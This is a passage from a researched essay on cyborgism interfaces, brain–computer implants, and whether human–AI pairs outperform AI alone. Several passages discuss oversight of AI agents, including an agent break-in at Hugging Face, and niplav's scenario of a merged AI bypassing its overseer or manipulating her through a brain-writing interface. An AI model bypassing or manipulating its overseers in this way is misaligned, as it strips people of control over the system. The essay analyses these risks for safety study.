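A team at the 2023 AI Safety Camp, a volunteer research programme, tried out the proposal and produced *The Compleat Cybornaut*. The programmer cosmicoptima rebuilt Loom as *loom(sidian)*, a plugin for the note-taking program Obsidian, where a keyboard shortcut generates several continuations from the cursor. Another programmer, rocketbro, adapted Loom's branching to chatbot conversations, so users could return to any message and follow a different reply without losing the old one.

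Kees's later work with Vanhanen, *Pantheon Interface* (2024), describes a program that reverses the usual roles by having the AI prompt the person. The user types her thoughts one at a time, as in a diary, and AI characters called daemons add questions or comments beside them. She can ignore these and keep writing. By default, each daemon drafts a long list of possible responses, then narrows it down to one. The daemons see her earlier thoughts on the current branch but not their own comments or one another's, so they can't converse among themselves.

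Loom users have to adapt to the model by finding the kind of document it will continue well. Kees and Vanhanen wanted the model to adapt to the user instead, so they moved away from base models. Their prompts had given base models interesting personalities, but these characters "would always collapse into chaotic nonsense" when given a user's ordinary notes, which looked nothing like the prompt. The pair therefore ran the daemons on chat models, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the default, and used a base model only to suggest what the user might write next.

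*Cyborgism* advised against relying on chat models because further training makes a model more goal-directed and narrows what it produces. Pantheon limits the model differently, letting it comment on the user's text but not continue it or act on it. This also protects the user's line of thought better than Loom does, because she writes the sentences herself, though the daemons' questions may still lead her. One early user found that the daemons had often generated better questions than the ones they finally asked. Kees and Vanhanen said they had selected for surprise to keep the daemons from repeating themselves, and agreed that this was crude. Users could at least see the selection by clicking on a comment, which showed how the daemon had arrived at it.

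### After models learned to act

Developers, meanwhile, supplied the missing pieces that Kees and janus had hoped to leave to people. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model towards outputs that score well. When developers apply it to a long task, such as repairing a program, they may score the model only at the end. Training can then reinforce an early choice for its effects many steps later. Predicting the next token of an existing text offers no such reward, which was the main reason for thinking that a model does not steer. That reason no longer applies to models trained this way.

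The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 showed a persistence and coherence that a person would have had to supply in 2023.

This changes the case for cyborgism in two ways. A small group that declines to build agents no longer prevents the missing pieces from being developed, though it may still have reasons not to contribute to them. And someone who works only with base models now gives up much more, because assistants are no longer clumsy and quick to lose track of the conversation. The guide to cyborgism had already predicted that companies would release fewer of their best models in base form. OpenAI made the base version of GPT-4 available only to a limited group of researchers.

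A person can still use Loom with a trained model, but her choices may count for less. *The Compleat Cybornaut* reports that RLHF makes a model's answers to the same prompt resemble one another. If eight continuations all make the same point, she has nothing to choose between, and generating eighty won't help. Users of ChatGPT in Loom tried to restore some variety by raising the temperature, a setting that brings the probabilities closer together:

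new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1/T)

If two options have probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent, a temperature of 1.25 raises the less likely one to about 15 per cent. But a model that has learned to give one sort of answer may only reword that answer, and the guide warns that higher settings soon produce gibberish. It also suggests using a base model to explore directions and a trained one to follow up the best of them.

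Later work on the idea has focused more on interfaces than on models without goals. In February 2026, LessWrong's topic page on cyborgism was still a stub. The posts it listed included Kuil's *Autostructures* and adiga's *Live Conversational Threads*, both from late 2025, and Alice Blair's *Cautions about LLMs in Human Cognitive Loops*, from about a year earlier. Sofia Vanhanen, who built Pantheon with Kees, now works on new interfaces for language models at Mosaic Labs, which she co-founded.

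*Sculpted Interaction*, an essay from the Autostructures project online by May 2026, blames the chat format for much of what goes wrong between people and AI. A chatbot presents its output as the words of a helpful character, and the user can easily accept it without checking whether it does what she meant. The essay also criticises coding agents for minimising the human work that goes into a finished product. In its alternative, the Metaformalism Copilot, AI writes the drafts and the person spends her time judging whether to trust them.

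Suppose a user wants to turn an argument into a mathematical proof. The copilot first breaks it into definitions and claims and shows which depend on which. She can correct this structure before the copilot writes out each claim in precise but readable mathematics. After she has checked that version, the copilot translates it into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs. She has to compare each version with the one before, because Lean will accept a valid proof even if the copilot has replaced her claim with a different one, such as 2 + 2 = 4.

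The copilot gives the person repeated chances to notice when the work has departed from what she meant. This approach gives up the strongest claim of *Cyborgism*, that only the person steers, because the AI proposes the structure, wording and code, and may well have tendencies of its own. The aim is more modest, but it suits the trained models that most people now use. The person must still look carefully each time, and there is only slight evidence that the copilot helps. Several friends tested it, and its developer has found it useful in some circumstances. It does not always break arguments down finely enough, and some requests are expensive because they contain 100,000 tokens. The developer designed it as an alternative to coding agents but has also adapted parts of it for use with one, Claude Code.

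## Would brain–computer interfaces give people better control of AI?

A person who works with a language model through Loom or Pantheon reads a screen and types her replies. Elon Musk, who founded the brain-implant company Neuralink in 2016, thinks typing is too slow for people to keep up with AI. In 2018 he said, "we have a bandwidth problem. You just can't communicate through your fingers" (quoted in Zheng and Meister, 2024, *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*). Bandwidth is the amount of information a link can carry per second. Musk wants to increase it with electrodes in the brain, so that people can be "symbiotic with AI".

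Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, also wants people and AI to join, but for a different reason. In his 2017 blog post *The Merge*, he argued that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so "a merge is probably our best-case scenario". He counted both electrodes and becoming "really close friends with a chatbot" as ways to merge. A faster link would not remove his worry, because two parties can communicate quickly and still want incompatible things. By May 2026 he was describing OpenAI's aim more modestly, as building tools "to augment and elevate people", which The Nation (2026) contrasts with the earlier post.

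### Patients' results and company plans

Neuralink's surgical robot sews fine threads carrying electrodes into the motor cortex, a part of the brain that directs movement. Software translates the activity of nearby neurons into computer commands. *The Merge*, Vance's magazine profile (not Altman's post of the same title), describes the first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, who has been paralysed from the neck down since 2016. He used to operate a screen with a stick held in his mouth. Since his operation in January 2024, he has been able to move a cursor by thinking about where it should go.

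Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which relies on the company's own publications, reports 21 participants by late January 2026 and open trials in four countries. Basenor's *Neuralink Reaches 26th Patient in Ongoing Brain-Computer Interface Trials* (2026) reports 26 by June, but its only evidence is a post on X. Neuralink raised $650 million in 2025. No health authority has yet approved the implant for general use.

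According to Neuralink, able-bodied people average 8 to 10 bits a second with a mouse. Tesla Mag reports that several participants reached this range and that one, Nick, passed 10 in his first week. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) says several exceeded the range, which seems to overstate the same announcement. Other participants typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. In July 2026 the company released a video of participants steering an electric wheelchair. 钛媒体's *420亿估值背后* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the company, says this shows feasibility but that safety, stability and effectiveness have yet to be proven.

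A bits-per-second figure is hard to interpret without knowing the test that produced it. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people reached only 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second with a mouse, and 0.3 to 0.5 with Brainfingers, a device that needs no surgery. Pointing tests like this one also assign the target, so they measure how well people can carry out a choice but exclude the time it takes to make one.

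Altman's company, Merge Labs, has much less to show. Infobae's *Nueva startup de Sam Altman de tecnología cerebral con chips* (2026) reports that it launched in January 2026 with $252 million from OpenAI, Bain Capital and others. Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch, reports a valuation of $850 million and says OpenAI will also supply the company with scientific AI models. Merge Labs plans to connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes and use ultrasound to send and receive information. Infobae describes a method that infers neural activity from changes in blood flow. Blood flow lags behind the neurons by a second or more, so such a device might observe a large part of the brain but be poorly suited to sending fast commands. UNIAN's *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ* says a commercial product could take years or even decades. It also reports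 that Altman would not want an implant, though he would like to think a question and have ChatGPT answer.

Neuralink's results come from people who could not use their hands, and at best they match performance with an ordinary mouse. Nobody has shown that a healthy person can direct a computer faster with an implant than without one.

### Three ways an interface might help

*Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, by the pseudonymous writer niplav, reviews the arguments and follows an earlier forum post in distinguishing three ways the interfaces might help. Enhancement improves a person's abilities, for example with a larger working memory or instant access to facts, and leaves her outside the AI as its user or overseer. Merging makes her thoughts, values or decisions part of the system that acts. An alignment aid uses brain recordings to teach an AI what people want.

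Training an AI on brain data doesn't require a person to direct the AI. Developers could record volunteers' brain activity this year and train a model on it next year, and the volunteers would have no more say over the model than writers have over a model trained on their text. niplav also doubts that the brain stores final goals separately from habits and plans, in a form a machine could copy. The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?* proposes learning from the brain more broadly, by studying how people interpret ambiguous instructions and cope with unfamiliar situations. This approach might produce an AI that needs less correction, but it would not make people better at correcting it.

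Enhancement and merging depend on a person making decisions while the machine runs. How much a faster link would help depends on how quickly that person can decide.

### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister estimate how much information deliberate behaviour carries by counting only differences that matter to the task. An advanced typist copying a manuscript produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so:

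2 words a second × 5 characters a word × 1 bit a character = 10 bits a second

Striking a key slightly harder adds no information, because the text comes out the same. At 10 bits per second, a person can select one of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, options each second.

Slow fingers can't explain all of this, because rates are similar when people hardly move. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and one record holder studied it for around 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits a second. He then took about 7 seconds to solve it. If his hands had been the main obstacle, he should have spent most of the time turning the cube.

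Zheng and Meister's other figures vary more than their headline number implies:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Listening to English | 13 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |

The estimates vary partly because researchers count different things. *What Needs to be Known* (2025) cites estimates of 39 bits a second for the sounds of speech and about 13 for its words. Counting every sound gives a higher total because a listener who knows the language can predict many of the sounds once she has recognised a word. The human rate is therefore better described as tens of bits a second than as exactly ten. Even 50 bits a second would be a tiny fraction of the roughly one billion that reach the senses.

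When a person makes choices and sends them at the same time, the slower process sets the pace:

rate of control ≤ the smaller of the rate of choosing and the rate of the link

Suppose a paralysed woman can make choices at 10 bits a second, but her interface carries only 1.5. Raising its capacity to 10 bits a second would make her almost seven times as fast, but raising it further to 1,000 would add no speed because she can't choose any faster. Healthy typists can already enter choices almost as fast as they make them, so the large gains that patients get from implants don't show that typists would benefit too.

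A faster link helps a little if the user must finish thinking before starting to type. Someone who thinks about an instruction for ten seconds and then types it in two would take ten seconds instead of twelve with an instantaneous link, a speed-up of 1.2 times. The speed-up would be larger for someone who already has a long message worked out, and smaller for someone who needs an hour to decide what to ask.

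Social Capital, an investment firm, uses the same estimate to argue for implants. It compares the brain to a fibre-optic connection that can reply only through a 1990s modem. This argument assumes that the brain makes decisions faster than the body can express them. Zheng and Meister think people only feel as if it does. People could do any of a thousand things in the next second, so they imagine they could do them all at once, but in practice they do them one at a time. Zheng and Meister call this "the Musk illusion" and predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, so he could use a telephone instead of an implant.

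The evidence isn't conclusive. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) notes that all the measurements come from people using their natural bodies, and says it is an open question how fast any hidden stream of plans runs. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei found the estimate "airtight" for conscious tasks but noted that unconscious processes such as walking could run much faster. That exception does little to support Musk's case, since people would presumably want to instruct a powerful AI deliberately.

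A person can still have substantial control at a low data rate. At 10 bits a second, she could supply 288,000 bits in an eight-hour day, far more than she needs to specify a goal. As with Ashby's choice of plumber, one bit can determine the outcome if the rest of the system reliably follows it. The harder problem is building an AI that follows instructions, and sending them faster won't help if the AI misinterprets them or has other aims.

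### Decoded speech and early signals

Recent implants decode language rather than cursor movements, but they are still slower than the 10-bit-per-second estimate. One implant that Zheng and Meister describe decoded imagined handwriting at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits a second. Another decoded attempted speech at up to 62 words a minute. Calculated the same way as the typist's rate, that is about 5 bits a second, half her speed. Such implants could restore conversation to people who have lost their voices, but their speeds remain within the range of ordinary human communication.

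Much higher bit rates usually describe the device rather than its user. Paradromics' *Think Fast* claims more than 200 bits a second for the company's implant, on a benchmark the company designed. A device that can distinguish that many signals may well decode speech more accurately, but the figure doesn't show that its user could make choices at that rate.

Matt Angle of Paradromics, a brain-implant company with an obvious interest in the answer, accepts that people decide slowly but argues in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that implants still need to record a great deal of data. A decoder may need thousands of signals to recover one slow decision correctly, just as a speed camera takes a detailed photograph to read the few characters on a number plate.

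Angle also objects to measuring life by decisions alone. He imagines a game in which a player throws a basketball into the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and the right hoop when it shows a dog. Each decision takes only one bit of information. A paralysed player could say "left" and have a robot throw the ball, but he would miss most of the fun. Zheng and Meister had suggested that people who can speak should direct an exoskeleton with commands such as "sip beer" and let it work out the movements. Angle thinks this is useful in the meantime but deprives people of the experience of acting for themselves. This is a strong argument for better prostheses, but it has little to do with keeping up with AI.

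Signals that appear before a person acts pose a more serious challenge to the 10-bit limit. Jiang explains that a decoder may predict a reach or a word before it happens, and may detect emotions that the person has not reported. If a machine could use these signals, it would not have to wait for the person to finish deciding.

But the brain may prepare several words and say only one, or prepare a movement and cancel it, so a prepared action is not yet a decision. Jiang therefore distinguishes what a device can decode from what the person has selected, recognised and authorised as her own. If the machine waits for her confirmation, she is what Baum and Laux call a gate, and the machine can act only as fast as she confirms. If it acts first and lets her object afterwards, she is what they call a switch, and the machine gains speed by making some decisions without her.

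Prediction can still save time when the person checks it. Suppose she wants to write a 60-character sentence, which carries about 60 bits and takes six seconds to type. If the machine guesses the whole sentence, she can read it in about two seconds and accept it with one keystroke. That makes her nearly three times as fast using only a keyboard. An implant might improve the machine's guesses, but most of the gain comes from having a good guess to accept.

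### Writing to the brain

An interface might also send information to the brain. The clearest success so far involves touch. Jiang cites a study in which stimulating the brain to produce tactile sensations improved a person's control of a robotic arm. The stimulation restored feedback that the person had lost through injury, much as Hardiman's designers had tried to let an operator feel a load.

Restoring sight has been far harder. Some implants stimulate the surviving cells of a damaged retina with signals from a camera. Zheng and Meister report that after decades of work, every recipient remained legally blind. They suggest having a computer describe the scene aloud instead, because people extract so little information from what they see. Angle agrees that a spoken description is probably more useful at present, but points out that it will not satisfy people who want to see their children's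 faces.

Jiang doubts that writing whole skills into the brain, as some enthusiasts hope to do, could replace practice. A pianist's skill depends on the size of her hands, the strength of her muscles and the way she corrects mistakes by ear, so another person could not play simply by receiving her pattern of brain activity. Stimulation may speed up learning, but the learner would still have to adjust the skill to her own body. Jiang leaves open whether an interface could write facts or abstract ideas into the brain. That would matter more to someone supervising an AI, but it is speculative for now.

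### Would an enhanced person keep up?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised similar doubts in *Superintelligence* (2014). Brain surgery can cause infection and bleeding, so a healthy person has less reason to accept it than someone who is paralysed, and can get most of the benefits from an external computer. People's eyes already take in data faster than their brains can make sense of it, and brains don't store ideas in a standard format that another brain or a computer could read. niplav notes that Bostrom was asking whether interfaces could produce superhuman intelligence, not whether they would make AI safer.

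Bostrom's medical objection may weaken as surgeons gain experience. Neuralink says it has recorded no serious adverse events caused by the device. But even if the true risk were 13 per cent per person, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no such event among 21 participants. Some of the threads in Arbaugh's brain also retracted after surgery, and the company says its later changes improved the signal in 18 of the next 20 people. A paralysed person might reasonably accept these uncertainties to use a computer again. They are harder to justify for someone who wants to type faster, although UNIAN reports that Neuralink hopes to implant healthy people by 2030.

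niplav's main objection is that even if enhancement worked, it would give overseers a fixed advantage over a machine that keeps improving. If an interface made overseers ten times as fast, and the AI's speed then doubled every year, the advantage would be gone in a little over three years. niplav also sees no way of supervising an AI that would be possible through an implant but not at a keyboard. Faster supervision helps only if people already have a method that works.

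AI developers could use the same implants. niplav expects a general increase in intelligence to speed up safety research and capability research alike, unless it also makes people wiser or safety researchers get it first. Brain research may also help developers, according to the "neural democratisation of AI" hypothesis that McCay (2026) developed with Michael Bain. Better neurotechnology would give researchers more data on how brains work, and they might use it to design AI that learns from fewer examples and needs less energy. More companies and countries could then afford to build advanced systems, and regulators would have more of them to watch.

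No one has shown that this will happen. McCay cites a 2026 experiment in which signals from the scalp improved a language model's performance by changing which parts of a text it weighted most, but that is far from a new design for AI. Still, anyone who supports interfaces for the sake of safety has to consider that they might bring the danger about sooner.

### Real-time oversight

Some researchers hope to use brain–computer interfaces to supervise AI. In *Scoping Brain-Computer Interfaces for AI Safety*, a talk about the next five years, Burns proposes to examine whether the interfaces could provide real-time oversight and faster intervention. niplav suggests that an overseer might use one to follow an AI's reasoning as it happens and notice when it starts to hide something. These are plans for research, so the case for them depends on which part of oversight is slow.

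An implant might save an overseer 0.2 seconds by removing the need to press a button. If she is watching a drone fly towards a wall and needs half a second to recognise the danger, the implant cuts her response time from 0.7 seconds to 0.5, which could prevent a crash. But if she needs 20 seconds to realise that an AI agent's command will delete the wrong files, the implant cuts her response time by only about 1 per cent. At 20 seconds each, the 70,000 messages and files that agents exchanged before the Hugging Face break-in would have taken one person about 390 hours to check, nearly all of it spent reading and judging them.

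*Leverage Laws* (2026) treats communicating with an agent and understanding its results as separate bottlenecks in ordinary work. Speech limits what a person can tell an agent to roughly 20 bits a second, but an agent can present its results far more efficiently with a good diagram than with a page of prose. Speeding up the person's replies therefore doesn't help when the exchange is slow because she can't understand the agent's work. Developers who want better oversight may gain more from clearer displays than from implants.

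An interface could also detect the brain's reaction to a mistake and stop the machine before the person consciously objects. Suppose that 10 of an agent's next 1,000 actions are harmful, the person notices them all, and the detector picks up 90 per cent of her reactions. Other brain activity also triggers it on 5 per cent of the harmless actions. It would stop 9 harmful actions and about 50 harmless ones, so roughly five out of six stops would be false alarms. Designers could ask her to confirm each stop, but she would then have to judge the action consciously. The detector might still be worthwhile where needless stops cause little disruption, but it cannot catch harmful actions that the person fails to notice.

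### What merging would mean

Musk's idea of symbiosis involves more than a better way to stop an AI. The writer Tim Urban, whom niplav quotes, explains it by comparing the AI to parts of the brain that people already regard as themselves. A hungry person says "I'm hungry", not that some region of her brain is hungry. Similarly, if a merged AI solved a problem for her, she would feel that she had solved it.

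An AI may have different aims from its user even if it feels like part of her. People in Wen and colleagues' experiment felt more in control when a computer silently ignored their mistaken key presses. An AI merged with its user might give her a similar feeling while it chose what she thought about next. She might also find its suggestions harder to reject, as with cyborgism.

niplav complains that nobody has explained how merging would make an AI safe, and tries out several versions. The person might rate possible outcomes, and the AI would pursue those she rated highest. She might do the long-term planning and leave short-term work to the machine, which would resemble cyborgism with a faster connection. Or she might be able to override the AI's choices directly. All of these give her a real part in the system, but they also assume that the AI will let her keep it. An AI that was pursuing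 some other goal would do better at it if it could bypass her or influence her answers.

Competition could have the same effect even if no AI is hostile. Once the machine is better than the person at most of the work, waiting for her decisions slows it down, and a company that removes her may outperform one that doesn't.

niplav argues that an interface that writes to the brain adds a further danger, because an AI might use it to take control of the person who was supposed to control it. People have long experience of manipulation through speech and some ability to resist it, but in niplav's view the brain has no comparable defence against a hostile signal sent directly to its neurons. A read-only interface would prevent this attack but would still give the AI detailed information about the person's psychology. The safest interface is therefore also the one furthest from merging the person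 with the AI. niplav nevertheless became slightly more favourable to the research, by a factor of perhaps 1.5, while still expecting other safety work to do more good.

### Coercion through implants

People could also misuse these connections. niplav mentions a 2020 forum post that examines whether brain–computer interfaces could contribute to stable worldwide totalitarianism. Jiang thinks more detailed recordings might allow a device to detect a preference that its user has not chosen to express. With such a device, the police could ask a user about the government and learn something even if she refused to answer. A device that could write to the brain might let them punish her immediately. Clynes and Kline's remotely triggered injections would also have overridden an astronaut's refusal, though only in an emergency.

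No current implant makes mass surveillance of thoughts possible. Neuralink's implant records movement signals from volunteers, and reading political opinions reliably would be much harder. The surveillance threat is a projection, as is the symbiosis between humans and AI that Musk describes.

People with implants already depend on the manufacturers. Zheng and Meister report that the major companies behind retinal implants went out of business and left patients with abandoned hardware in their eyes. Someone who could lose her voice or her job without an implant can't easily refuse a software update or a higher subscription price. She may also have to hand over her brain data unless the law protects it.

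If Musk is right that unaided people will fall behind, healthy people will face the same kind of pressure. Employers would prefer applicants with implants, and workers who didn't want brain surgery would find it increasingly hard to refuse.

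## Do people coupled to AI outperform AI working alone?

The hope that close coupling with AI will keep people in control depends partly on how well people and AI perform together, because few companies or armies will choose an arrangement that does much worse than AI alone. An employer who wants faster work, for example, may hire neither applicants with brain implants nor those without them if an AI does the job better by itself.

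A person working with an AI may outperform the person alone and still do worse than the AI alone. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, calls the pair's gain over the person alone augmentation. It calls the gain over the better of the two partners synergy, which is also what Di Santi and Florida's amplification index measures. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 70 per cent of cases correctly, an AI 90 per cent and the pair 85 per cent. Augmentation is 15 points and synergy is minus 5, so the doctor has good reason to want the AI, but patients would do better with the AI alone. A study that never tested the AI alone would report only the 15-point gain.

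### Freestyle chess

Chess has the longest record of people and machines competing both separately and together. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, recalls playing 32 chess computers at once in 1985 and winning every game. In 1997 he lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue. In 1998 he introduced "advanced chess", in which each player consults a computer during the game. Players had an hour each per game in the first match, which ended in a 3–3 tie, according to History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event*.

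Freestyle chess tournaments allowed any combination of people and programs. A team that combined the two became known as a centaur. Laboratorium's *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition* (2010) quotes Kasparov's account of one such event in 2005. Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. The winners were two American amateurs using three computers, who beat grandmasters with better hardware. Kasparov thought they won because they were good at getting their programs to look deeply into the positions that mattered.

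*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that centaurs, or humans paired with chess programs, consistently won a series of eight freestyle chess tournaments between 2005 and 2008, although chess programs could already beat the best human players.

Human–computer teams probably did play better than computers alone in freestyle chess, but by less than their tournament victories suggest. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan used Stockfish 4, a stronger program from 2013, to judge 850 performances from those tournaments and 849 by computers alone in the same years. Freestyle teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's choice of move, but they did slightly worse than the computers when he ranked performances by average error size. The best computer results on that measure came from matches with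 longer time limits than the freestyle events, and the extra time may have improved those results.

### When the advantage ended

In chess, people remained useful to programs for more years in slower games. The economist Tyler Cowen listed what people contributed in Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013). A person could tell the program which lines to stop examining and when to move, or prepare a trap based on the opposing program's known openings. Most importantly, she could notice where two programs disagreed and ask both to look harder. All of this takes time. By 2013, people had added nothing for years in games lasting a minute or less. At 90 minutes a game, the best teams of people and programs had been ahead of programs alone in about 2008, but by 2013 some players on a computer chess forum thought that the person no longer helped. They agreed that she still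 helped when each move could take a day.

Five years later, DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself, was so strong that Cowen thought cooperation between people and programs was over for the time being. In Marginal Revolution's *Is the age of man-machine cooperation over in chess?* (2018), he still expected people to become useful again once several programs that strong disagreed with one another. Such programs did arrive, but another program now chooses between them, according to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024).

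People working with programs kept their advantage over programs alone longest in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use any program. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, describes how this advantage declined in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. In 2017 he beat the Russian champion with a new move that he had thought of himself and then checked by computer. From about 2021, programs based on neural networks made such discoveries very hard. The winner of the 5th championship finished with 12 more wins than losses, while Edwards needed only two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from a clerical error. Strong events now regularly end with every game drawn.

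Those draws are weaker evidence than they look because both players have computers. They show that neither person could improve on the programs enough to beat the other, but they don't show that a person with a program would lose to the program alone. Still, if people added much, the better players should sometimes win.

*Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern as saying that the era of centaurs, or human–computer teams, lasted barely a decade in chess and at most a year in Go. He considered it irresponsible to have presented centaurs as a stable future for human work, since chess programs were obviously going to improve. A reader objected that we can learn little about most human activity from games with fixed rules and no hidden information. Gwern replied that the people who drew hopeful lessons from chess had generalised in the same way. That is a fair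 criticism of them, but it doesn't show that other work will follow the same course.

### Finding the weaker partner's good moves

A weaker player can still contribute to a team with a stronger one. Shoresh and Loewenstein simulated centaurs, or human–AI teams, by pairing two chess programs. Maia had learned to imitate strong amateur players, and Leela had learned only from games against itself. When they recommended different moves, a "manager" chose between them. The team played 1,000 games against a version of Stockfish, with a win worth one point and a draw worth half a point.

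When the two partners, Maia and Leela, were about equally strong, Maia alone averaged 0.40 points per game and Leela 0.35. With a much stronger chess program as the manager choosing between them, the team averaged at most 0.50. A manager that had learned from game results which partner to trust in which positions, without seeing the moves they recommended, reached 0.54. An "oracle" that could simulate how each choice would play out reached 0.80. Choosing well between two mediocre players therefore improved results a great deal, and knowing when to trust each partner helped the manager more than being strong at chess.

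Shoresh and Loewenstein then kept Maia the same and paired it with three increasingly strong partners. The learned manager still produced a small gain with the weakest of the three, but none of the realistic managers produced one with the two stronger partners. The oracle continued to find useful moves from Maia, but it had access to the opponent's program, which no real player has, so its score shows only that Maia offered useful moves.

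The chess expert that managed the equal partners would have averaged 0.94 by ignoring both and playing its own moves, which is better than even the successful teams did. Anyone with a machine good enough to judge a pair's suggestions should consider letting it do the work alone.

As the machine improves, the person working with it also has fewer mistakes to correct and more good decisions to spoil. If a program finds the right move 98 times out of 100, she can correct at most two moves but could ruin any of the other 98. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* calls such a person an "asymmetric error channel". She may still help by choosing the programs, setting them up or deciding what they should try to achieve. Research cited in the review found that once players had strong programs, ordinary chess skill predicted results less well, and skill at selecting and tuning the programs mattered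 more.

### The meta-analysis of 2024

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, looked for the same pattern outside chess. They searched 5,126 papers and kept 74 that reported how well people, AI and the two together did on the same task. These papers contained 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 and 370 separate comparisons. The team registered its plan beforehand, which made it harder to pick a convenient analysis afterwards.

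Hedges' g puts scores as different as diagnostic accuracy and writing quality on a common scale by dividing the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the scores. On this scale, the human–AI pairs scored 0.64 higher than people alone but 0.23 lower than whichever partner was better alone (95 per cent confidence interval for the difference, −0.39 to −0.07). If scores follow a bell curve, the average pair would beat about 74 per cent of unaided people's results but only about 41 per cent of the better partner's.

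The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the pairs beat both partners by 0.46. When the AI was better, the pairs fell short of it by 0.54. One team's experiments, which used the same design for different tasks, illustrate the contrast:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

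In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when the AI is wrong. A person who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for overruling an AI that can tell them apart. This fits Douer and Meyer's finding that the students who were worst at judging the length of the factory items gave too much weight to their own opinion.

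The type of task also mattered. Pairs lost 0.27 when choosing from fixed options and gained 0.19 when creating something, such as a text or an image. The gain came from only 34 comparisons and could have been due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. People and AI can divide creative work more easily, with the person supplying the idea and the AI the routine detail. In the only three experiments that assigned each partner separate parts of a task in advance, pairs did better than either partner alone by 0.22, though this could also have been due to chance.

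These figures describe the AI systems of the early 2020s. If AI has overtaken people on more tasks since then, more human–AI pairs should now do worse than the AI alone. But Vaccaro and colleagues had to exclude any task that either the person or the AI could not do alone, and pairs are most valuable on those tasks.

### Learning when to trust the machine

An October 2026 reanalysis of the same 74 papers found that most of the experiments gave people little chance to get better at working with AI. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* calls the earlier verdict "overly pessimistic". A German news report, *Max-Planck-Institut*, describes the study, led by Julian Berger and Stefan Herzog, in more detail. Only 10 of the 74 papers included experiments that told participants whether their decisions had been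 correct. When participants received this feedback and the AI explained its recommendations, the pairs tended to outperform the better partner working alone. Pairs did clearly worse than that partner when they had explanations without feedback, and feedback without explanations made no clear difference.

This makes sense if explanations help only people who can find out which ones to believe. But no experiment varied only the feedback. The few that provided it may have differed in other ways, such as using easier tasks. Berger and Herzog's team acknowledge that they have not shown cause and effect, and it is unclear whether their finding applies to chatbots.

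People might also learn to avoid counting the same evidence twice. According to WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, which describes an MIT study, AI advice can make a human–AI pair less accurate when the person doesn't realise that it repeats what they already know. Suppose a radiologist starts with even odds that a patient has a tumour, and a shadow on the scan raises them to 4 to 1. An AI detects the same shadow and also gives odds of 4 to 1. If she treats the AI's odds as independent evidence, she will multiply the two and arrive at 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. The correct odds are still 4 to 1, or 80 per cent, and her false confidence may lead her to skip a test that the patient needs.

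People can also learn from a machine and then work without it. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* describes an experiment in which researchers extracted ideas from AlphaZero that did not appear in human games and taught them to four elite grandmasters, who then played better on their own. They did not have to outperform AlphaZero for this to be worthwhile. Four players is a very small sample, but the experiment shows that people can learn from a machine far stronger than any person.

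### How much a person slows the work

A pair that makes better decisions may still lose on speed. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the limit. It originally described computer programs in which only some of the calculations could run in parallel. Let a job take one unit of time, of which a share s requires the person. A machine does the rest k times as fast as before, so the new time is s + (1 − s)/k, and:

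speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / k)

If a person must do 10 per cent of the work and the rest runs 20 times as fast, the job takes 0.1 + 0.9/20 = 0.145 of the original time, so it runs 6.9 times as fast overall. The person's part still takes 0.1 of the original time however fast the machine becomes, so the speed-up can never exceed 10.

| Share that needs the person | Rest 20 times as fast | Rest 1,000 times as fast | Upper limit |
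|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 6.9 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 17 | 91 | 100 |

Improving the machine from 20 to 1,000 times human speed makes almost no difference if the person does half the work, but makes the job more than five times as fast if she does 1 per cent. The reader who doubted that cyborgism would speed up research by even 50 per cent was in effect assuming that people would still do about two-thirds of the work.

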